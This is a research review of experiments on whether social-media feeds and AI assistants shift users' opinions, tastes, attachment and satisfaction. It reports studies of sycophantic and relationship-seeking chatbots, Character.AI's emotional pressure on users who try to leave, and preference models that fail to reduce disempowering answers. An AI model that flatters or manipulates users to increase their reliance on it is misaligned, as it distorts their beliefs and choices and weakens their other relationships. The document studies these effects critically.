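Political opinions are easier to track than a taste for woodworking because researchers can ask people the same questions before and after a change to their feeds. The best-known results are null. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the political content these users saw changed substantially and they used the platforms less, but neither their polarisation nor their political attitudes changed detectably. Another experiment, on Facebook alone, varied how much people saw from sources on their own political side and also found no effect. Studies of YouTube have found little evidence of filter bubbles, meaning feeds that close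 in around a person's existing views, but this is only indirect evidence about opinions because it concerns what people are shown.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off might be the wrong test, because if a feed has a lasting effect early on, removing it years later will change nothing. In summer 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm both on and off without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between users who switched feeds and users who stayed on the feed they already had.

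| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Finds the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
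| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with, how warmly they felt towards each party, or their well-being. The comparison for switching the algorithm off had about three times as many people as the one for switching it on, so a small sample does not explain the missing effects of switching off. However, the people who started on the chronological feed had all rejected X's default, and they may respond differently from other users to an algorithm.

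Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by a combination of exposure and users' own choices. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and people who saw it began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those activists after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feeds kept some of its slant. The change in their opinions may therefore have lasted because they were still seeing conservative content. The opinions that changed were also mostly about current events, where seeing different news could change what people believe without changing what they value.

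A more targeted experiment on X changed users' exposure to only one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*) built a browser extension that used a language model to find political posts expressing hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, with feeds left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

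People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American public feeling. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large as these estimates. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the difference had disappeared by the survey the day after the experiment. There was no later survey, so how long the change in warmth lasted is unknown.

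Neither version of the feed significantly affected time spent, visits, likes or reposts, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience. A deployer that tracked only engagement would therefore not have seen that the ranking was changing how users felt about their political opponents.

### The case for preference discovery

A sceptic can accept most of these results and still argue that recommenders don't change tastes. People may have stable tastes but know them poorly, and learn about them by trying what a feed recommends. Zielnicki and colleagues cite an experiment that gives this view some support. It found that recommendations on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, affect choices both by making people aware of a film and by giving them information about how much they are likely to enjoy it.

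Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, work out what a person would learn in this way. In their model, a consumer's enjoyment of a product is

u = α + x·β + ε,

where x lists how much of each feature the product has, β lists how much she truly likes each feature, α is a known baseline, and ε is chance, such as her mood that evening. Her true tastes β never change. She doesn't know them, and estimates them from everything she has consumed so far, much as a statistician fits a line to data.

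What a viewer learns about her own tastes depends on which features appear together in the shows and films she watches. Suppose a hypothetical viewer's true liking is 2 for courtroom scenes and 2 for slow pacing, but she believes the figures are 4 and 0. If a streaming service offers her only slow courtroom dramas, she expects 4 units of enjoyment each time and gets 4 on average, so she never discovers her mistake, however many she watches. A single slow film without a courtroom would start to correct it, because she would expect 0 and get about 2.

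Experience can even make one of her estimates worse. Suppose her true liking is 3 for each feature, but she still estimates 4 for courtrooms and 0 for slowness. A slow courtroom drama then gives her 6 when she expected 4. If she is equally unsure about both features, she raises both estimates, which moves the one for courtrooms further above the truth.

Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider can control how quickly people learn their own tastes without knowing what those tastes are. Offering more of the feature combinations that dominate a person's past consumption slows learning the most, while breaking up those combinations speeds it up. So even if recommendations change only what people learn about their tastes, and not the tastes themselves, a company could keep demand for its own products too high for years by never letting people try the features separately. In the Netflix results,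 by contrast, the improved recommender relied less on hits and led people to try more titles.

The paper is theoretical, so it shows that fixed tastes could produce shifting and inconsistent choices, but not how often they do. It also suggests a test. If tastes are fixed, people who start with different feeds should make similar choices once they have all had enough varied experience, but some difference should remain if the feeds changed their tastes. The field experiments above did not include this test, and simulations like those described earlier cannot replace it, because the researchers decide in advance how the simulated users change.

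### Use, tastes and opinions

The evidence is strongest for effects on how much people use an app. Better or more personalised feeds increased use in randomised experiments on three platforms, and the payment experiment shows that using an app less now leads people to use it less later. We don't yet know how much of that habit comes from the recommender and how much from messages, friends and having a phone within reach.

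Field studies provide almost no evidence about whether recommenders change people's tastes or merely reveal them. Exposure alone can explain the Netflix results, recommender updating can explain most of the sleep campaign's results, and preference discovery could account for much of the rest. But these studies were not designed to detect changes in taste, so their failure to find any is only weak evidence that tastes stay the same.

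There is good evidence that a feed can shift some opinions slightly within weeks, at least on X. Party identification did not change there, and the three-month experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no change in attitudes. Those experiments removed the algorithm for people who had already used it, often for years. They could have missed most of its influence if that influence comes soon after people start using it, as the results from X suggest.

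## Do AI assistants change what people want?

Outside researchers can run experiments on assistants that would require a company's cooperation to run on most recommenders. They can take a freely available language model, or rent one from OpenAI, change how it treats people, and randomly assign volunteers to different versions. They also decide whether the model learns about its users during the trial. If it doesn't, a lasting effect can't come from the system updating its profile of them, which was the best explanation of what followed the Chinese sleep campaign. The drawback is that the volunteers are paid to talk to an assistant on a schedule, which differs from how people use one at home.

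### A month with a friendlier model

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. Every weekday for four weeks, each participant talked for five to ten minutes with a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The versions differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. Their replies ranged from formal and distant to ones that included jokes, claims of the model's own feelings and experiences, and confidences to the user.

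The researchers set the level of friendliness with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to those a language model computes from text at a certain layer. They trained the vector so that adding it made friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made distant ones more likely. A multiplier, λ, set its strength at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can undo it. When simulated users asked partway through for more of a friend or more of a tool, models that followed written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

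The study also randomly assigned people to talk about their own emotional lives or debate British policy, and randomized whether the model had memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most of the results.

After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Slightly more than half of that change came from higher ratings for the relationship-avoiding versions, which rose by 0.19 points per session, while ratings for the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17. Participants found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout the month.

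The relationship-seeking versions also affected how attached people became. The table shows how much higher people scored with these versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones, again on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over ("separation distress") | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Wanting to bring problems to it, or acting on what it said | +2.7 |
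| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The lead in sadness grew over the month. The lead in feeling understood shrank, because people came to feel less understood by every version and the drop was steeper with the friendlier ones.

The friendlier versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social contact before and after the month, and the researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial was precise enough to detect even a modest benefit or harm. People felt a little better straight after talking to a friendly version, but this improvement also faded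 over the month.

All these figures compare a friendly model with a distant one, so they don't measure how a month of talking to either model affects people compared with talking to neither. Steering the model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Scores on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tried to 89% at the warmest, though these settings went somewhat beyond those in the trial. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness may therefore come from the model agreeing with people more.

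### Wanting more while liking less

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may stop enjoying the machines and still feel driven to play them. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this. They measured liking by participants' ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting by their sadness at the end of each week. They then estimated whether each measure rose or fell for each participant over the month.

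| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency formation. The classification uses the direction of each change and ignores its size, so the figure does not mean that nearly a quarter of users became dependent. Sadness also rose on average in every condition, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. Someone whose ratings slipped slightly and who was a bit sorry when the study ended would fall in the same group as someone who had begun to crave the conversations.

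A fairer way to judge the friendly models is to compare how often each kind of model produced this pattern. Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a "number needed to harm", an epidemiological term for how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected. "Harm" here means the pattern in the ratings, not an injury. The number is 1 divided by the difference in risk. It was 23 in this case, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Given the overall rate of 23%, that means roughly 25% of people with a friendly model and 21% with a distant one showed the pattern, so most of those who showed it would probably have done so anyway. Between people who discussed their emotions with a friendly model and people who discussed politics with a distant one, the number needed to harm fell to 11, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

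Sadness is also a doubtful measure of wanting. A student can be sorry that a good course has ended without wanting to take it again. The answers about future companionship are more relevant because they concern what people expect to seek out after the trial, and the analysis accounts for their answers from before it began. But people may not do what they intend, and the published results do not cover the months after the trial.

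The study did include one test of behaviour. At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either finish at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the model. About 44% stayed. On average, though, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to friendly models than to distant ones, partly because surprisingly many said goodbye to the coldest version.

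Participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as people in a separate trial were after a single conversation. The 1,506 people in the single-conversation trial came from the same pool, but people were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and those willing to sign up for a month of daily chats may differ from the rest. The same weakness affects two other findings: that people were keener on AI companionship after a month than after one session, and that a month of political debate improved emotional health relative to a single session while a month of emotional conversation did not. Within each trial, participants were randomly assigned a version and a topic.

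The participants may simply have discovered a want they already had. A man who had never thought of telling a machine about his divorce might try it, find that it helps, and reasonably plan to do it again. The falling ratings and the lack of any health benefit are evidence against this being the full explanation. So is the single-conversation trial, where a friendly model made no significant difference to people's intentions a month later, although one conversation also gives a person less to learn from. The longer trial was not designed to separate a new want from a discovered one, but it shows that an assistant's manner, which its deployer chooses, can raise people's stated demand for AI company within four weeks.

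### Friends who take more effort

A user's demand for an assistant also depends on her alternatives, and often the alternative is to talk to someone she knows. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied that alternative in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o throughout and varied only how it responded to people's views. The sycophantic version affirmed those views. The neutral version set out several perspectives without taking a side, and a second pass by the model removed any remaining validating language. A third version, used in some of the studies, challenged the user.

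In the first study, people said that when they need advice, they want understanding and recognition far more from friends and family than from an AI, but want practical information about equally from both. In a second study, people who discussed a personal situation with one of the assistants rated the sycophantic one well above the neutral one for understanding and recognition, but no better for information. The sycophantic assistant therefore provided what people in the first study had mostly wanted from friends and family.

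Another 592 people named someone they would normally consult, discussed the matter with one of the assistants, and then predicted how a conversation with that person would go. Those who talked to a sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make themselves understood, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the matter enough. Both effects were small, about a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation respectively.

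The main trial lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 American adults. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations about their own lives, and a control group had none. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with their real-world social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. They were also 0.37 points closer, on another seven-point scale, to treating the assistant as equal to friends and family for personal advice. They spent as much time with other people as before.

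People who used the sycophantic assistant also did not feel significantly less understood by the people around them, but they felt almost as well understood by the assistant. With the neutral version, people felt 0.56 points better understood by humans than by the AI, and with the sycophantic version the gap was 0.13. A statistical analysis linked the lower satisfaction to this narrower gap, which suggests that people were judging their friends against a standard set by the assistant. Another possible explanation is that the assistant took users' side in quarrels and turned them against the other person. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on a further 1,099 people and found no increase in blame, but they tested the effect of only one conversation.

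This is an unusual change in the outside option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman values a talk with her sister at 5 and a talk with an assistant at 4, so she calls her sister. If she gets used to being understood at once and the call is then worth only 3.5 to her, she will open the assistant instead, even though neither the sister nor the assistant has changed.

If she actually enjoys the calls less, the outside option has lost value. If she only expects them to be hard work, she has a false belief that one call could correct, but only if she makes it. The trial provides evidence of lower satisfaction and the single-conversation study provides evidence of expected effort, so both may be happening.

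The difference in satisfaction is a fifth of a point, which would change the choice only of people who were already nearly indifferent. That would fit with the finding that nobody cut down on time with other people. The researchers had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, not a main test. Among the main tests, those of feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and inflated self-image showed no significant effect. The study compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, so the result concerns sycophancy and not the use of assistants in general. It is unknown whether satisfaction recovers when people stop, or drops further after a year. The effect does seem to apply to ordinary users, since it was not concentrated among people with weak social ties.

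In a separate study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% picked the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

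### A more flattering model that people wanted slightly less

A large experiment on ordinary decisions suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a list of thirty, which included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a share index and working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after chatting for a few minutes with an assistant, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

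After each chat, participants said whether they would like the same chatbot for a later task, and for a randomly chosen 1% of them the answer counted. About 65% wanted it again. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. Participants also rated that version very slightly less useful and less enjoyable. By comparison, demand differed by 5.6 points between OpenAI's older GPT-4o and its newer GPT-5.2. If flattery reliably increased demand for assistants, the effect ought to have appeared in these results.

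The ordinary assistant brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would drive them apart. It also made answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct one. The likely reason is that even an agreeable assistant mentions things the user had overlooked. The more sycophantic version left the gap between the two sides about where it was without any chat, so its agreement mainly cancelled the benefit of the information.

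People in one experiment favoured the sycophantic assistant, while people in the other wanted it slightly less. Length of use can't explain the difference, because both groups judged the assistant after a few minutes. It does limit what the second experiment can show about slower effects, since nobody can form a habit or start comparing an assistant with a family member during three-minute chats about unrelated puzzles.

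The amount of sycophancy may better explain why the results differ. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with one from which they had removed validation, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic assistant with an even more sycophantic one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary version, 62% of the considerations the assistant raised already supported the user's leaning, and the instruction increased this to 77%. Both results make sense if people like some agreement but not too much. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern for relationship-seeking, with appeal, attachment and intentions all highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at λ = 1. Conlon and Schwardmann suspect that present models are near the level people like best.

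If that is right, competition for users would push assistants neither towards ever more flattery nor back to neutrality. The evidence on what companies are doing depends on the trait measured. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 54 other models and found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale, with the median 2025 model at about λ = 0.28. The two traits overlap, but a model can become friendlier without agreeing with users more.

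The task probably matters too. People may mind flattery more when working out their tax, where it could cost them money, than when deciding whether to end a friendship, where they may want above all to feel understood. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more eager to consult the assistant on complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less eager on moral ones. In the British trial, talking about emotions instead of politics raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points, a larger effect than that of the model's friendliness. None of these experiments offered the same range of styles for both personal and practical questions, so we can only guess how much of the disagreement comes from the dose and how much from the task.

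### Heavy use and lost practice

In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 people, which Tech Policy Press describes in *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction*. Researchers randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke to the chatbot, and what kind of conversation they had. In every condition, people who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialise less. Because the amount of use was not randomised, it is unclear whether heavier use caused these differences.

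Participants in the ChatGPT trial chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or lonely people talked for longer. Allcott and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of phones by paying a random group to use them less. The ChatGPT trial does show that heavy use and a poor social life occur together often enough that a deployer shouldn't take long hours as a sign that a user is doing well.

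The randomised evidence on skills is more direct but covers a shorter time. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, the people who did worse after losing their AI also gave up more often, which suggests that some of the loss is in patience rather than ability. Someone who has just had instant answers may find it tedious to work out the next one, and may be back to normal the following morning. While they last, lost patience and lost skill look the same in a deployer's figures, because both leave the user worse off without the assistant than if she had never used it. The difference matters to the user, because an evening of impatience does little harm, while a programmer who can no longer find her own bugs has lost part of her living.

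Better performance with an assistant doesn't show whether a person's own skill has grown or decayed. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more accurate after a chat about the task in front of them, but none of them repeated a task alone later, so the gain could have come from learning or just from relying on the assistant's knowledge. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite Chen and colleagues (2025) on how AI can raise productivity in the short run but reduce longer-run gains. To find out whether a skill has decayed, a researcher would have to test people without the assistant some weeks later and compare them with others who had spent those weeks practising unaided.

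### The dispute over addiction

Some researchers think the heaviest users are addicted. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) based this view on 334 Reddit posts in which people said they were addicted to a chatbot or worried that they might be. They compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, such as relapse and conflict with the rest of a person's life. They found people absorbed in role-play and fantasy worlds, people attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and people who could not stop asking it questions.

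*Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a UBC News report on the study, quotes a user who kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and mentions another who had chest pain when not chatting. It also reports that Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, warns people who try to delete their account that they will lose "the love we shared". Some users cut down by taking up writing, drawing or other hobbies. For those who were emotionally attached, building relationships with people helped most, as one would expect if they kept using the chatbot partly because their alternatives to it were weak.

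Because the researchers looked for posts about addiction, the study can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. It also has no comparison group, so it can't separate the chatbot's effects from problems people already had. For example, loneliness is among the contributing factors, and a lonely person without a chatbot might have spent as much time on a video game. The posts do show that some people keep using a chatbot against their own wishes, even when it harms their work, study or relationships. This report counts that as dependence, whether or not it meets a clinical definition.

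Others object to the clinical language. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid construct. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review, takes a middle position. It gives the example of Replika, a companion app whose users reacted with grief and anger that resembled withdrawal when it removed erotic role-play, but accepts that this may not be clinically diagnosable.

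The most sceptical recent assessment is a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by a team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the team reviewed twelve studies of robots and chatbots and found that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The team accepts that people form bonds that matter to them, but says researchers often use "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for quite different experiences.

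Attachment and problematic use are both demanding standards. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore, and suffers when they are apart. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness at the end of a week's conversations, which relates only to the last of these. Use is problematic when a person has lost control of it, lets it crowd out other priorities, or continues despite real harm. A man who calls his friends a little less because an assistant is easier to talk to would meet none of these criteria, even though his demand for the assistant would have grown.

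The review also has weaknesses. It is not meant to be exhaustive, and it assesses the studies in prose without pooling their results. The records of the original database search had not survived, so the team checked each included study against published records, dropping two sources and adding one they had missed. Two of the twelve studies were preprints that had not been peer reviewed. With so few studies, failing to demonstrate addiction is weak evidence that nobody is addicted, particularly if the people worst affected are a small minority who rarely appear in a general sample.

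## What do satisfaction ratings record when the product can move them?

A product can influence how satisfied users say they are, as well as how much they use it. Satisfaction ratings therefore don't fully avoid the problem with engagement metrics, even though users give their own verdict and nobody has to guess why they stayed. The company may ask before the product's effects have appeared. A user may be pleased on impulse with something she would not choose on reflection. The product may have changed what she compares it with. And the people who disliked it may have left, so nobody asks them.

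These four faults need different remedies. For example, asking later helps if the company asked too early, but the ratings will then miss more of the unhappy users, who will have left by then.

### Asking too early

Suppose a man asks an assistant to write a message to his former partner. He likes the draft, presses thumbs-up and sends it. That evening she blocks his number, and he wishes he had used his own words. The company still counts the answer as a success, and if it trains on ratings, the model will learn to write more messages like that one.

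The timing of a rating matters more for some tasks than for others. If the man had asked for a spreadsheet formula, he would have known within seconds whether it worked, but advice about a quarrel or a career can take months to prove good or bad. Early ratings can also reflect novelty, as in the month-long British trial, where the friendlier assistants lost most of their lead in appeal.

### Impulse and reflection

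In the model behind the earlier chips example, Kleinberg and colleagues call the user's impulsive side system 1 and her reflective side system 2. After each item, system 1 carries her on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise system 2 decides whether she stays. Each item is worth v on average to system 2 until she has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. For each item, she also gives up W, the value of what she could have done with the time.

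On average she sees 1/(1 − q) items that she wants, followed by p/(1 − p) items that she doesn't. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Raising p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, makes sessions longer and leaves the user worse off. The table uses the invented values from earlier, v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | Items per session | Net benefit to her |
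|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A company that can change only p, and that wants the longest sessions, will raise p until the user gets nothing from her visits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds for any values of the other parameters, as long as she would have visited at p = 0. If the company raises p slightly further, she quits abruptly after a long run of rising engagement. None of this requires the company to change her preferences, since v, q and W stay fixed.

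Engagement can also be a misleading measure of benefit when users aren't acting on impulse. Suppose a woman wants to learn to fix a tap, and five good videos, each worth 3 to her, would teach her how. If the app offers vaguer videos worth 1.5 each, she may need ten. Her session doubles in length, and her net benefit falls from 10 to 5, after subtracting 1 per video for her time. Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, the more engaging content is either more moreish or, as in this example, takes longer and gives less value per item. Moreish content is not always bad, because it may also be more enjoyable. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

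Whether a rating escapes this problem depends on which of the user's two systems gives it, the impulsive system 1 or the deliberate system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a survey after the session as a rough measure of how much system 2 benefits. That is reasonable if the survey asks whether the time was well spent. A like or thumbs-up during the session is a less convincing measure because it may come from the same impulse that carries the user on to the next item.

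If survey answers reflect system 2's view, a company can learn from comparing them with session length. Suppose each item is worth 6, the user has had enough after two items on average, and impulse keeps her going 90% of the time. In the model, one-item sessions leave her 5 better off on average and four-item sessions about 7 better off, but twenty-item sessions leave her 6.5 worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a company that finds ratings that rise and then fall as sessions get longer could conclude that its content is valuable but hard to leave, and could help people stop. The company would miss this pattern if it looked only at the average over all her sessions, which is still slightly positive, at 1.

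### The effort of steering a recommender

A user who knows her impulses mislead a recommender could try to correct it by ignoring items she would enjoy. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. In his model, a user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive system 1 decides for how long. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold people longest, and infers each user's type from her choices.

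One of his examples is a person who plays music while working. Calm music would serve her best, but she is a fan of a singer whose songs hold her attention longer and distract her. She can teach the algorithm to play calm music by refusing the singer's songs, but each time she refuses one, she misses a song she would have enjoyed.

If users like her are common enough on the service, the algorithm plays calm music without much effort on her part. If most of the others really do want the singer, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks ahead by more than

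r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

steps, where r is the benefit she gets from each kind of music. With invented benefits of 10 for calm music and 8 for the singer, she has to look more than 5 steps ahead. If the singer's songs are worth 9 to her, she has to look more than 10 steps ahead. A user with less foresight accepts the singer's songs every time, and the algorithm goes on playing them.

A button for signaling her lack of interest reduces the burden, even though pressing it takes effort and gives her no pleasure. Suppose the singer's songs keep her listening twice as long as calm ones, and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort. The threshold then falls from 5 steps to 3.5. She can now listen to some of the singer's songs and use the button to tell the algorithm that she wants something else.

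Shirali's result is purely mathematical. It assumes that users know what benefits them and that the algorithm has information about how each type of user behaves, but real users and algorithms have less information than this. The result still gives a reason to collect explicit signals. A click on "not interested" can give a recommender information that watch time doesn't, as long as the company uses the click to decide what to show that user.

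### A different standard of comparison

People often judge a product against their expectations or the alternatives. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of AI assistant users with 388 responses, though many of its results are based on fewer people. The 100 ChatGPT users who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while the 39 who had tried another assistant first rated it 2.82. By comparison, the average ratings of the three highest-rated assistants, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, differed by only 0.02.

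Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later assistants against their first. However, people who started with another assistant may have wanted different things, or may use ChatGPT only for jobs their favourite does badly. Most respondents came from online technology communities and each answered only once, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap comes from the order in which people tried the products. The survey does show that ratings of the same product can vary much more with users' histories than average ratings vary between rival products.

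A product can also change the standard by weakening its users' alternatives. If Ana, from the earlier example, rates her product by how much better it is than her best alternative, her rating rises from 1 to 3 as that alternative gets worse. When the product's quality then falls from 6 to 4, her rating returns to 1. She is as satisfied as on her first day, although she is worse off than before she started using the product. If she rates the product on its own merits, her rating stays at 6 while her alternatives get worse, so it doesn't reflect that loss either.

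Users' standards can rise too. A user who is used to good answers may give a lower rating to an assistant that is as good as ever, so a falling score doesn't prove that a product has become worse.

### Users who leave

Suppose 50 of an assistant's 100 users rate it 8 and the other 50 rate it 4. The mean is 6. If 30 of the low raters leave, the mean among the remaining 70 is about 6.9, although the assistant serves nobody better than before. If the company then releases an update that lowers everyone's rating by half a point, the mean will be about 6.4, still higher than at the start.

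Awan and colleagues think something like this may explain why people who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it (a correlation of 0.18). Long-standing users may also have learned to get better answers.

Unhappy users can leave only if they have an alternative. In the survey, 82% of the people who gave complete answers used at least two assistants, so most of them could switch easily. If a product has weakened its users' alternatives, the 30 unhappy people in the example may stay, and the mean will remain at 6. A company whose unhappy users stay can therefore have a lower satisfaction score than an equally good rival whose unhappy users can leave, and anyone comparing the scores would wrongly conclude that the rival's product was better.

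### What Claude users gave a thumbs-up

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) compared users' ratings of Claude with a language model's assessment of whether each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

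An assistant could distort beliefs by confirming a man's theory that his colleagues are spying on him. It could distort value judgements by declaring a woman's partner toxic instead of helping her work out what she thinks. It could distort actions by writing every message a user sends to someone he is dating. The researchers measured the potential for distortion because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what she did afterwards. They separately recorded conversations with signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message.

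| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up compared with the average |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions | Higher for all three |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Higher |
| Signs of a distorted value judgement or action, often with regret | Much lower |

Users gave conversations lower ratings when they had noticed that something went wrong. A user who now believes in a plot against them has no reason to complain, and in the examples Sharma and colleagues describe, most such users kept believing. Asking people later would therefore uncover more regrets but miss many false beliefs. The lower ratings also come only from people who expressed regret in the same conversation, so someone who regretted a message but never went back to say so would have left any earlier thumbs-up in place.

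The study has several limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful assistant. People who like to be told what to do may also rate everything more generously. The pattern held in every subject area, so the subject of the conversation alone does not explain it. More than 95% of the model's classifications were within one level of human judgements on a four-level scale, but this test is lenient because it counts "mild" as agreeing with "moderate".

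Sharma and colleagues also offer a more favourable explanation: the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer", which they do not consider harmful in itself. Many people are glad to let a doctor choose their treatment. A shy man who asks for help with a difficult letter and gets a good one has good reason to press thumbs-up, even if the conversation is flagged as potentially distorting his actions. Some people do come to regret what they did on an assistant's advice, but those cases don't show how many of the other flagged conversations ended badly.

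Sharma and colleagues then tested whether training would reward such answers. Companies often train a preference model on human judgements, then use its scores for an assistant's answers as the reward in training. The team had a language model write 3,600 conversations in which a user invites the assistant to take over, for example by asking what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer, meaning one that accepted the invitation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers for each conversation, and another model judged which were disempowering.

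The researchers used a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the highest-scoring answer from a growing number of candidates. The share of disempowering answers picked changed very little as the number of candidates grew. It would have risen if the model always favoured such answers and fallen if it always avoided them. The model therefore favoured disempowering answers less than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it did little to reduce them.

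The conversations were artificial, and the judging was noisy. Two answers with the same advice sometimes received different labels because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The test also covered only one company's preference model. Training can change a model's behaviour much more than choosing among 32 of its answers.
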